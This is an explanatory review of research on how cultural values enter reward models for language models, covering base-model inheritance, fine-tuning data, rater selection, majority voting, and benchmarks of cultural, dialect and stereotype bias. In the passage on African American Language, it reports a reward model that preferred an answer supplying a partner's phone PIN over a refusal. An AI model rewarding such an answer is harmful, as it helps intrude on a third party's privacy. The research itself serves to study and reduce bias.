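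Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked over 13,000 people in 61 countries to choose between money now and more money later. They were studying discounting, which means giving a reward less weight because it comes later. The same kinds of inconsistency appeared across the countries, and extreme or inconsistent choices were more common where inflation and inequality were high. Someone who takes the money now may expect inflation to erode the later payment, so a system could be wrong to infer a cultural preference for the present from such choices.

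### Between countries and within them

Krys and colleagues cite World Values Survey data on how important people consider religion, a question on which cultures can be far apart. Differences between cultures account for 50% of the variance, or the spread of answers around their average, so the other half is between people who share a culture. The Global Preferences Survey suggests that the cultural share is smaller for risk and patience. Germany and Bhutan are near opposite ends of the range for ideal happiness, yet 14% of Germans and 18.5% of Bhutanese gave the answer that was unusual in their own country.

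Nearly half a million Moral Machine users gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religious views, and none of these reversed any of the nine preferences or had a sizeable effect on one. Although these demographic groups differed little on average, individuals within them could still disagree a lot, because two women of the same age, income and religion can choose differently.

Some judgements hold nearly everywhere researchers have looked. People want at least some happiness, and they would rather a car spared a human than a pet, or five people than one. Every culture prohibits some kinds of killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that in all 45 countries Bago and colleagues studied, diverting the trolley was more acceptable than pushing someone in front of it.

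However, "nearly everywhere" mostly means places with internet access. Most people think deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm, but Awad and colleagues cite studies that did not find this distinction in some small-scale societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* also describes a comparison in which villagers from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to choose the greater good over a moral rule.

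### How a survey can create or hide differences

Translation could explain some of the apparent disagreement. For the trolley puzzles, Awad and colleagues had the text translated into each language and back, which catches wrong words but not every difference in connotation. "The ideal person" might suggest a contented neighbour in one language and a saint in another. The Moral Machine allowed a better check because many visitors never opened the written descriptions, and the same three clusters appeared among people who relied on the pictures alone. Spain also clustered with its European neighbours rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America, which is evidence against language as the main cause.

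People also use rating scales differently. Some groups often choose the extremes, which raises averages when most answers are already above the midpoint. Krys and colleagues report that this habit is more common in less developed countries, so it would tend to hide northwestern Europe's high ideals rather than create them. But a habit of staying near the middle could lower a country's measured ideal even if its people want the same things as people elsewhere.

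Inattentive answers add noise, which usually makes real effects look smaller. In Bago and colleagues' study, about 47% of Eastern participants failed the attention check for their trolley question, compared with 38% of Southern and 34% of Western participants. If the team had kept everyone, an equally strong effect could have looked weaker in the East. However, the main analysis excluded 80.6% of participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas, and those who remained may be unusual in other ways. The effect of physical force remained when the team included the people who knew the dilemmas.

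Online samples can understate or overstate how much countries disagree. Among the trolley participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young graduates in Seoul and São Paulo may have more in common with each other than with their grandparents, which would make the world look more uniform than it is. But if a website reaches a broad public in a rich country and only an educated elite in a poor one, some of the gap between the two countries comes from education rather than nationality.

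Even a real difference between countries may not come from different values. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that Japanese respondents were much keener than British ones to protect pedestrians. It gives communitarian values as a possible reason, but also lower car ownership and recent news about accidents. It describes the result as consistent with the Moral Machine, although Awad and colleagues found that the preference for pedestrians was about equally strong in all three clusters of countries.

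### Where one reward function would be nearly harmless

A single reward function does little damage when almost everyone ranks the options in the same order. For example, a car that favours a person over a dog would do what most respondents in each of the three clusters wanted, even though the preference was weaker in the Southern cluster.

The strength of a preference matters when two goods conflict. Suppose a car must hit either two elderly people or one child, and its reward function gives 1 point for each life saved plus a bonus for saving a child. The car will save the child if the bonus is above 1 and the elderly pair if it is below 1. Two countries could agree that youth should count for something and still want opposite decisions. Bigman and Gray's participants would mostly object to having the bonus at all.

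Happiness has a similar threshold. If someone's life satisfaction is 3 out of 9, rewarding a system for raising it would fit nearly everyone's ideals. At 7, the person is already above the average ideal outside northwestern Europe, and a system that keeps trying to raise it could sacrifice things the person values more, such as harmony with others or religious duty.

In Footbridge, the disagreement is mainly within countries. In the average country, 51% of respondents accept pushing, so any fixed rule about it goes against roughly half of the respondents there. A separate reward function for each country would help where the majority accepts pushing in one country and rejects it in another, but it would still go against large minorities in both.

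## How do cultural values get into a reward model?

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but developers' decisions also affect what it learns. Developers choose the text that trains the base model, the examples for fine-tuning it and the prompts that raters will see. They also decide whom to hire as raters, what instructions to give them and which of their judgements to keep. Any of these decisions can build one culture's view of a good outcome into the reward.

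### The base model's text

Researchers often name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the largest source of training text for language models. According to *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025), about 46% of the archive is in English and 6% in Russian, the next most common language.

Language is only a rough guide to culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find pages with cultural content in a large web collection and record which places they described. Among the English pages, 18% described the United States and 8% India. Among the Spanish pages, 32% described Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain. Training a model on these Spanish pages would expose it to far more about customs in Spain than in Mexico.

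Developers can also deliberately change the mix of training data. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek removed text reflecting specifically American views from DeepSeek-V2's training data, and the model then scored lower on tests of agreement with American norms.

Training a model on more text from a culture does not always move it towards that culture's values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found no shift towards Arab values in AceGPT-7B, a model with extra training on Arabic text. The paper attributes this result partly to its test, a survey of ten questions in English. Arabic text may also have less effect when it is added to a finished model than when it is included from the start of training.

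### What a reward model inherits

Base models seemed the likely cause of the split between the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models, and Christian and colleagues checked whether the pattern was general. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama, with 54 prompts that were variations on a few questions. Half the prompts asked for something like the greatest thing ever, in one word, and half asked for the worst. For each prompt, each reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer, and the team ranked the scores.

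They then looked up words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships with others. With a prompt for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. With a prompt for the worst thing, both differences reversed. Cohen's d was between 0.40 and 0.43, which the team calls a medium effect.

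The reversal matters because a model could rank a word highly just because the word is common in its training text. The team also tested words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, but the differences between Llama and Gemma on those words did not reverse between the best thing and the worst thing, so they are much weaker evidence of a difference in values.

The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the ten top-scoring words of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

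To find where the difference began, Christian and colleagues looked at how likely Llama and Gemma themselves were to produce each word. The same pattern appeared in the chat versions and in the base models, before any training on preferences. The team also used the formula for a trained model in reverse, to work out a reward from the probabilities before and after training. Gemma can play the part of the model before training, and Llama the model after it:

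implied reward of a word = log(Llama's probability ÷ Gemma's probability) ÷ β + a constant

With β = 1 and the constant left out, if Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10%, the implied reward is about 1.4. If Llama answers "Love" 5% of the time and Gemma 50%, it is about –2.3. The team weighted the real results by the average of the two probabilities to keep words that neither model would use from filling the list. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came top and "Love" came second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

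### How much preference data it takes to shrink the gap

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the small chat versions of Llama and Gemma and used the same preference data and training settings for both. With 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and never closed.

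The team then used a different dataset and varied its size from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences. More data brought the two models closer, and it took roughly 100,000 preferences to mitigate the difference. That may not be enough in other cases. Another team's two reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, although that team's training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

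The experiment shows that reward models inherit values from their base models. It doesn't test for a divide between the West and the rest of the world, because Meta and Google are both American companies. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and the gaps with both other families remained after training on 100,000 preferences. These results don't establish that Qwen's lean reflects a Chinese emphasis on relationships, because Gemma leans the same way relative to Llama, and three model families are too few to separate the effect of a country from other differences between developers.

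*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a short workshop paper, compares Western and Chinese models and reports that the Western ones put values such as "Autonomy" first, while the Chinese ones put "Harmony" first. This fits a cultural explanation better, but the paper studies language models in general and does not trace the difference into reward models.

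### The examples for fine-tuning

A reward model built from a fine-tuned language model also inherits the changes from fine-tuning. Two studies compared language models before and after fine-tuning, but neither shows the effect on a reward model.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed four chatbots, all small and now several generations old, from base model to finished product. One test used transcripts of a game in which a player gives hints and a partner guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, all speaking English, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. The Mistral base model guessed correctly about 8% of the time for all three groups. One developer's fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for the American games, 20 for the Nigerian and 15 for the Indian, opening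 a gap where there had been almost none. Training on preferences afterwards changed these results much less.

The results for other languages were more encouraging. The developers of the chatbot Tülu 2 meant to fine-tune it on English, but about 13% of their examples were in other languages. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. Another chatbot, Zephyr, was fine-tuned on data that was 99.9% English, and it became worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine. The modest number of non-English examples in Tülu 2's data seems to have made a large difference.

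To compare chatbots' opinions with people's, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions answered in seven countries. Every finished chatbot had moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but had hardly moved relative to opinion in Germany and Australia. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before fine-tuning and preference training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterwards. Meta had not released the version between those two stages, so outsiders could not tell how much of the shift came from each.

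Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, studied which countries models choose when they have to pick one. They wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?", told the model to choose the place itself, and translated everything into 24 languages. Eight chatbots from 2024 and 2025 mostly chose a country where people speak the language of the question, and otherwise favoured Japan and the United States. Across their 10,560 English answers, the chatbots referred to Japan 2,893 times.

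To see when this habit appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their chat versions, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, on a scale where 1 means every country comes up equally often. The score fell in seven of the eight pairs and rose very slightly in the other. Six of the eight chat versions also mentioned more countries than their base models, even as answers became concentrated on a few of them. For the OLMo models, the team could also test a version that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. In one model, the score dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 with fine-tuning and was 0.64 after preference training. In another, it dropped from 0.77 to 0.65 and then recovered to 0.71.

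The comparison is imperfect because a base model only continues text, so the team had to give it an unfinished sentence instead of a question. Mentioning a country also doesn't show that a model favours that country's values, since a chatbot could pick Japan to illustrate family life without having learned to favour Japanese ideas about families. Still, the base models spread their answers more evenly, so it is hard to attribute all of the skew to their training text.

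### The prompts

Raters can only judge what the developer shows them. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model and one of the first large uses of RLHF, OpenAI drew on prompts that customers had sent to an earlier model. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) notes that OpenAI took up to 200 prompts from each user. People who already used the product heavily therefore had the most influence over which prompts the raters saw.

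Sahu and colleagues measured how often cultural content appears in data from different stages. Their count included festivals, food, social norms and stereotypes.

| Collection | What it is for | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for base models | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data | 18% |
| PRISM | Preference data from an international group of raters | 50% |
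| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 24% |

Sahu and colleagues describe cultural content as declining at each stage of training data, but their own figures rise between fine-tuning and preference data. The large drop after the web text is partly a result of their method. They searched whole web pages but only the prompts in later data, and a long page has many more chances to mention a festival. In a fairer comparison, of prompts with prompts, UltraFeedback has somewhat less cultural content than real conversations do, and PRISM has twice as much. Human checkers often disagreed about what counted as cultural, so small differences in the table mean little.

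A case from Ryan and colleagues shows why the choice of prompts matters so much. They tested the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling with 554 questions from the forum Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in 181 countries as answers. The reward model gave Britain, Canada and Japan high scores and North Korea very low ones. Its ranking matched a 2017 poll of Americans with a correlation of 0.93. (The team compared it only with American polls, and people in many other countries might also put North Korea last.)

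Yet the Starling chatbot, which was trained on this reward model's scores, did not reproduce the ranking. Its own ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries hardly came up in training, so the reward model had little chance to change how the chatbot ranked them. If they are right, the training prompts determine which of a reward model's values reach the chatbot. The lack of relevant prompts that kept this bias out of Starling could also keep out a correction. For example, a reward model might learn about family duty from raters in fifty countries, but a chatbot trained only on prompts about spreadsheets would learn none of it.

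Even with a good prompt, the candidate answers may be too similar for a rater to express a view.

### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to Ryan and colleagues, most were English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. For an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI surveyed its raters and reported that they came from a range of countries but were "more likely to be White and American".

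The group of raters for InstructGPT was too small to represent any country, but it included Southeast Asians as well as Westerners, so the raters' nationalities may not fully explain the model's values. One possible explanation is that raters weren't free to judge only by their own preferences. OpenAI trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

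*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, treats clear instructions for raters as essential and warns that poor ones can systematically bias the feedback. Clear instructions can also bias it, because they reflect their writer's view of a good answer. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from an ageing parent, and the instructions tell raters to favour answers that support the user's own choice. A rater who believes that families should decide together will still mark down an answer that says so if she follows the instructions. A rater from another country who followed them would do the same.

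Some developers have replaced human raters with an AI model at this step. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers for three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied. The apparently American ranking in Starling's reward model therefore arose without human raters comparing answers for it. Developers who use GPT-4's judgements may also pass on any values it acquired from its own training text and raters.

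OpenAI was unusually open about who its raters were. Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT had not reported their raters' demographics. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues still described the training data of proprietary models as undocumented, though they were writing about training data in general and did not survey what each company discloses about its raters. PRISM, by contrast, records where its raters live, so researchers can study them by country.

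### Screening for agreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes how OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them as labellers. The researchers labelled a set of texts as sensitive or not, counting as sensitive anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political content. They measured how often each candidate's labels agreed with theirs. Candidates also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.

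A company has good reason to use such a test, because it needs people who read carefully and notice when a text could hurt someone. But what counts as offensive or judgemental varies between cultures, and an agreement score doesn't distinguish a careless candidate from one who disagrees.

Suppose a company tests job candidates on how often they agree with its researchers across 100 comparisons. In 80 of them, one answer is plainly better, perhaps because the other contains a mistake. The remaining 20 depend on values. A careful candidate who gets all 80 right but disagrees with the researchers on the other 20 scores 80, the same as a candidate who shares their values but makes a mistake on one comparison in five. If the pass mark is 85, both fail. If the company recruits in a country where most people see those 20 comparisons differently, it will mainly hire the people there who agree with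 the researchers. It could then truthfully report that its hires come from many countries, even though they mostly share the researchers' values.

A developer could avoid much of this by testing candidates only on comparisons where one answer is clearly better, or by having people from several countries supply the reference labels.

### Throwing disagreement away

*RLHF Deciphered* reports that agreement can be low even among raters who pass the same test. A developer who treats this disagreement as noise may collect several judgements on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice.

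Labeling each comparison by majority vote can underrepresent minority preferences in the reward model's training data. Suppose 30% of the rater pool prefers answer B to answer A, and three raters drawn at random judge the pair. The majority chooses B only about 22% of the time. With five raters, the figure is about 16%. If the developer keeps only comparisons on which all three raters agree, B wins about 7% of those that remain.

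When disagreement follows cultural lines, strict filtering leaves mostly the pairs on which the cultures already agree. The reward model then gets little training data on the questions that divide them, and its scores on those questions are more likely to reflect its base model. Keeping every judgement avoids this loss, though standard training would still average the judgements into one reward.

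### Can national values pass through everyday conversation?

Raters' values could affect how they judge even ordinary answers about cooking or travel, and a model trained on those judgements might learn the values too, without anyone intending it.

Researchers tested for this effect in a small experiment on PRISM, using ratings from people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They included only conversations in which the raters had not been steered towards values or controversial subjects, and collected about 600 pairs of answers per country, each with a clear winner. For each country, they trained a copy of a very small Qwen model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. They then gave the four copies international survey questions about unrelated issues. If the models had picked up national values from the ratings, the Chilean copy should have matched Chilean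 opinion especially well.

None of the four copies was reliably better at matching its own country's opinions. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries' opinions slightly less well than those of other countries. All four were closer to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. This gap would be expected if the base model's views had survived the training, but it could have other causes, since the number of survey questions also differed between countries.

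The copies differed a little in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks. A statistical classifier using 22 features of style could tell the two apart 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

The experiment used so few pairs and so small a model that it could easily have missed a real effect. Christian and colleagues needed more than a hundred times as many preferences to bring their two reward models close together. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a developer can change a model's opinions just by having new people rate everyday conversations.

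### What new raters could change

New raters can most directly change the preference data on questions where people's values differ. They can do this only if the prompts raise those questions, the instructions let raters use their own judgement, the screening test doesn't remove those who disagree, and the developer keeps their answers. The developer decides all of these things, and changing them costs little compared with training a new base model. A developer who recruits raters worldwide but changes none of these things may end up with much the same reward model as before.

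New raters can also change the fine-tuning examples if people write them. InstructGPT's raters wrote sample answers and also compared answers. But many collections of examples now contain answers from other language models, and new raters have no influence on those answers or on comparisons made by an AI grader.

New raters cannot change the text that trained the base model. They can only work against its effects, and there may be too little data for that. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, and although each can supply more than one preference, the total is still small next to the 850,000 preferences in the collection that Christian and colleagues drew on. Their experiments also measured only whether two reward models became more alike. Testing whether raters from a particular culture could pull a reward model towards that culture's values would better show what new raters can do.

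The base model also affects the result twice, because the reward model and the chatbot each start from it. Even if feedback from new raters changes the reward model, the chatbot may still rarely give the answers those raters prefer.

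## Whose values do reward models and chatbots favour now?

Researchers can test whose values a finished model favours by comparing its answers to survey questions with people's answers. Chatbots are hard to test this way because they may refuse to answer or give a different answer the next time. Reward models are easier to test because they score any answer the researchers supply.

### From scores to opinions

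Elle turns a reward model's scores into something like a poll result. The model scores every answer on the questionnaire, and a formula that extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers converts the scores into shares:

share of answer A = exp(reward of A) ÷ the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers

Suppose a survey asks whether adult children must look after their ageing parents, and a reward model scores "agree" at 0, "neither" at 1 and "disagree" at 2. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and dividing each by their total gives the shares in the first row below. The two countries are invented.

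| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Match with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9% | 24% | 67% | |
| Country A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.51 |
| Country B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.86 |

The match depends on how far the model's answers would have to move to equal the country's. For Country A, 47 points must move from "disagree" to "neither" and 51 from "neither" to "agree", a total of 98. The maximum is 200, when all 100 points move two steps. The distance is therefore 98 ÷ 200, or 0.49, and the match is 1 − 0.49, or 0.51. Researchers average the match over all the questions. When the answers have no natural order, Elle uses a different distance, but the idea is the same.

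The result also depends on how widely the scores are spaced. With scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the model would rank the answers in the same order, but its shares would be 30%, 33% and 37%. Its match with Country A would rise to 0.77, and its match with Country B to 0.88. A reward model that gives all answers nearly the same score can therefore appear to represent almost everyone.

### Which Americans?

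Elle tested seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, Ultra and three from the OpenAssistant project. One test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with extreme political views and some religious groups ranked low.

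This complicates the common picture of AI models as educated liberals. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, whom Elle cites, described ChatGPT as left-libertarian in 2023. The seven models ranked the groups fairly consistently, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42 for education groups, so the finding about education is less secure.

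The spacing of the scores could explain some of this. A model with weak preferences spreads its answers evenly, so it best matches whichever group is most evenly divided. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another more than people who merely share an income bracket, and that alone would lower their ranking. Spacing might also explain why the match depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for one of the OpenAssistant models. Elle suggests that more capable models might match people better, but flatter scores would also improve the match.

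### A lean towards secular answers

Survey options are short and artificial. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on full answers instead. They matched each of 24 questions from PRISM, such as whether family is important, with a statement from the World Values Survey. GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each question, one leaning towards agreement with the statement and one towards disagreement, and rewrote both in 16 styles.

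Six models chose between the answers. Four were general language models acting as judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), and two were trained reward models from Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. With no information about the user, the six largely agreed in favouring answers that gave God little importance, showed little national pride and did not call for more respect for authority. They differed over abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

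Researchers often place World Values Survey respondents on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put quality of life first. The models leaned strongly towards secular values and moderately towards self-expression. Ghate and colleagues placed 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents in that quarter of the map, and 41% in the opposite quarter, which combines traditional and survival values.

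Two of the six models build on Alibaba's Qwen, so the lean is not limited to American base models. China is itself one of the more secular countries in the World Values Survey, so the lean does not show that Qwen has acquired Western values.

Some of the lean may be a preference for neutral answers. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that in some pairs, the answer further from a given value was more neutral rather than opposed to it. In one example about religious belief, a judge had to choose between an answer that affirmed faith and one that acknowledged secular alternatives. A model that favours answers with room for both believers and unbelievers would choose the second and be counted as secular.

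### Telling a model whose values to use

A secular default would matter less if developers could override it by describing the user. Elle tested three kinds of description: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the user's group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. They had small effects, and most reward models matched a group better without them.

Ghate and colleagues had more success, though they gave the models much more information. Each invented user's profile combined about 200 value statements from a real survey respondent with four style preferences. The best model chose the answer that suited the user 42% of the time without this profile and about 75% with it. When the team supplied only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy rose above 99%. That last figure is partly a result of selection, because the team had kept only conversations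 that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. But it still suggests that the models' main difficulty was finding the few relevant statements among the 200.

The team also tested cases where values and style conflict. For example, a religious user who likes short answers might be offered a long answer that fits her faith and a short one that doesn't. Unless the instructions said which mattered more, the models chose the answer in the preferred style about two times in three. Skywork's Qwen-based reward model did so nearly three times in four. The relevant value might have been hard to pick out in a profile with 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the team repeated the test with four of each, and the models still favoured style.

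Feedback from more countries may not be enough to correct a reward model's cultural bias. Raters' choices reflect both what an answer recommends and how it is written. If reward models learn style more readily than values, new raters could change the tone of a chatbot's answers while its advice stays much the same.

Chatbots seem easier to direct, at least on surveys. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT models with survey data from 107 countries. The main result, as summarised by Ghate and colleagues, was that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompting, asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country. According to *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), this reduced the bias for 71% to 81% of countries and failed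 for the rest. The models Tao and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

### Knowing what other people value

Cultural prompting can work only if the model knows what people in the country think. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, tested whether models know this. According to Zewail and Figueroa, two of its authors, the team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024 to fill in a questionnaire as an average citizen of each of 48 countries, then compared the results with answers from more than 90,000 people.

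The questionnaire covered six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. One statement about purity was that people should treat the human body as a temple. The models overestimated how strongly people hold some values, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. They also tended to overestimate overall moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* that the stereotyping was especially strong for the Middle East.

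These are factual errors about what people value. A model could accurately estimate how much Moroccans value purity and still give purity no weight in its own advice. But if a developer used a model that makes these errors in place of Moroccan raters, its choices would understate a value that many Moroccans hold, and the reward model would learn from those choices.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on their benchmark, CARB, which has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each in the culture's own language. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. For each one, a model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The team generated the wrong answers by giving language models information that did not match the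 culture in question.

| Model acting as judge | Average of ten cultures | Chinese | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 76.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 75.9% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 74.7% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

The two Chinese models scored only two or three points higher than GPT-4.1 on Chinese questions. All three scored lower on Arabic questions than on Chinese ones, although the questions differ between cultures and may not be equally difficult. Safety was the domain where scores were consistently high. Scores on values were the lowest and varied the most from one culture to another. A test with one right answer is also a poor measure of values, because people in the same country often disagree about them.

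### The language of the question

A model that serves people worldwide should judge an answer by its content, whatever its language. Zhang and colleagues translated answers into ten languages and checked whether reward models still gave them similar scores. Consistency varied with the model and the language of the prompt. Among the reward models that output a plain score, the one that had done best on CARB was fairly consistent with Chinese prompts, while the next two favoured English.

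The team also altered answers to questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed the central cultural fact, while others removed the culture's name, rephrased the text or translated it. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the fact did. Weaker models reacted more to the surface changes, so training a chatbot with one of them could teach it to mention a culture by name without getting the customs right. Zhang and colleagues then trained models to write out criteria suited to the culture before judging. A small Qwen model's score on CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, higher than any model in the table without this training, though the training data included examples the team had prepared for this purpose.

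Prompting a chatbot in another language does not necessarily bring its answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one multilingual model about civic and moral issues in several languages. Its answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. On personal and bioethical questions, the answers clustered around values typical of those countries. They were more spread out on political violence, so the answers did not move towards Western values on every topic.

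Differences in language matter within a country too. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes a test of 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has two answers, one better than the other. The researchers translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using rules that speakers had checked, and compared each model's accuracy on the two versions.

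All 17 reward models were less accurate on text in African American Language than on text in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. The reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when it was in African American Language. When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers in the prompt's dialect.

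These results may partly reflect the translation, which can produce text that no speaker would write. When the researchers used sentences people had actually written, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two had no clear preference. That test was also limited, because most of the sentences came from social media and were not replies to a prompt. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of harm than the preference for mainstream answers, because users may not want a chatbot to copy their dialect. *Rejected Dialects* cites research in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

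### Better models, same biases?

These problems do not always shrink as reward models improve, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026). The study checked 27 reward models and chatbots that can serve as reward models. One test, StereoSet, gives the start of a short text and two ways to continue it. After a sentence about an Arab man, for example, one continuation calls him a pacifist and the other calls him a probable terrorist.

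Skywork's Llama-based reward model, which had led RewardBench among models of its size, favoured stereotypes on some topics and disfavoured them on others. It chose the stereotype in about 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about occupation, but 43% about race and 40% about religion. Because these tendencies largely offset each other, the model looked almost neutral overall, choosing the stereotype in 51% of pairs.

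Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was –0.37, which could be chance. The race and religion correlations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models from the same base-model family, so they may have little to do with the quality of the reward models. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models.

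General benchmarks are also a poor guide for developers choosing a reward model to train a chatbot that handles culture well. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 different reward models and tested them on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on CARB explained more than 60% of the differences in the chatbots' results, while their scores on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%.

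### When the wording changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how researchers ask the questions can change which culture a model appears to favour. If so, results from this way of measuring values may depend more on the questionnaire than on the model.

Small changes in how a question is presented can change a language model's moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models do not stand. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models answer "no" more often than "yes", even when two questions are logically identical. A model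 with this bias would look traditional if a survey asked whether divorce is acceptable, and liberal if it asked whether divorce is wrong.

Test results for reward models also depend on how the prompt is worded, even though these models don't have to produce answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the reward model InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. This fell to about 13% when they added an instruction to continue the text. In a test of everyday morality, another model chose the acceptable action 39% of the time with one prompt and 99.6% of the time with a clearer one.

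*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that language models reproduce the range of human opinion better when researchers ask them directly what proportion of people would give each answer, and when the scenarios are clearer. However, the models were poor at estimating how wrong they were likely to be, so a confident estimate of Moroccan opinion, for example, would still need checking against what Moroccans themselves say.

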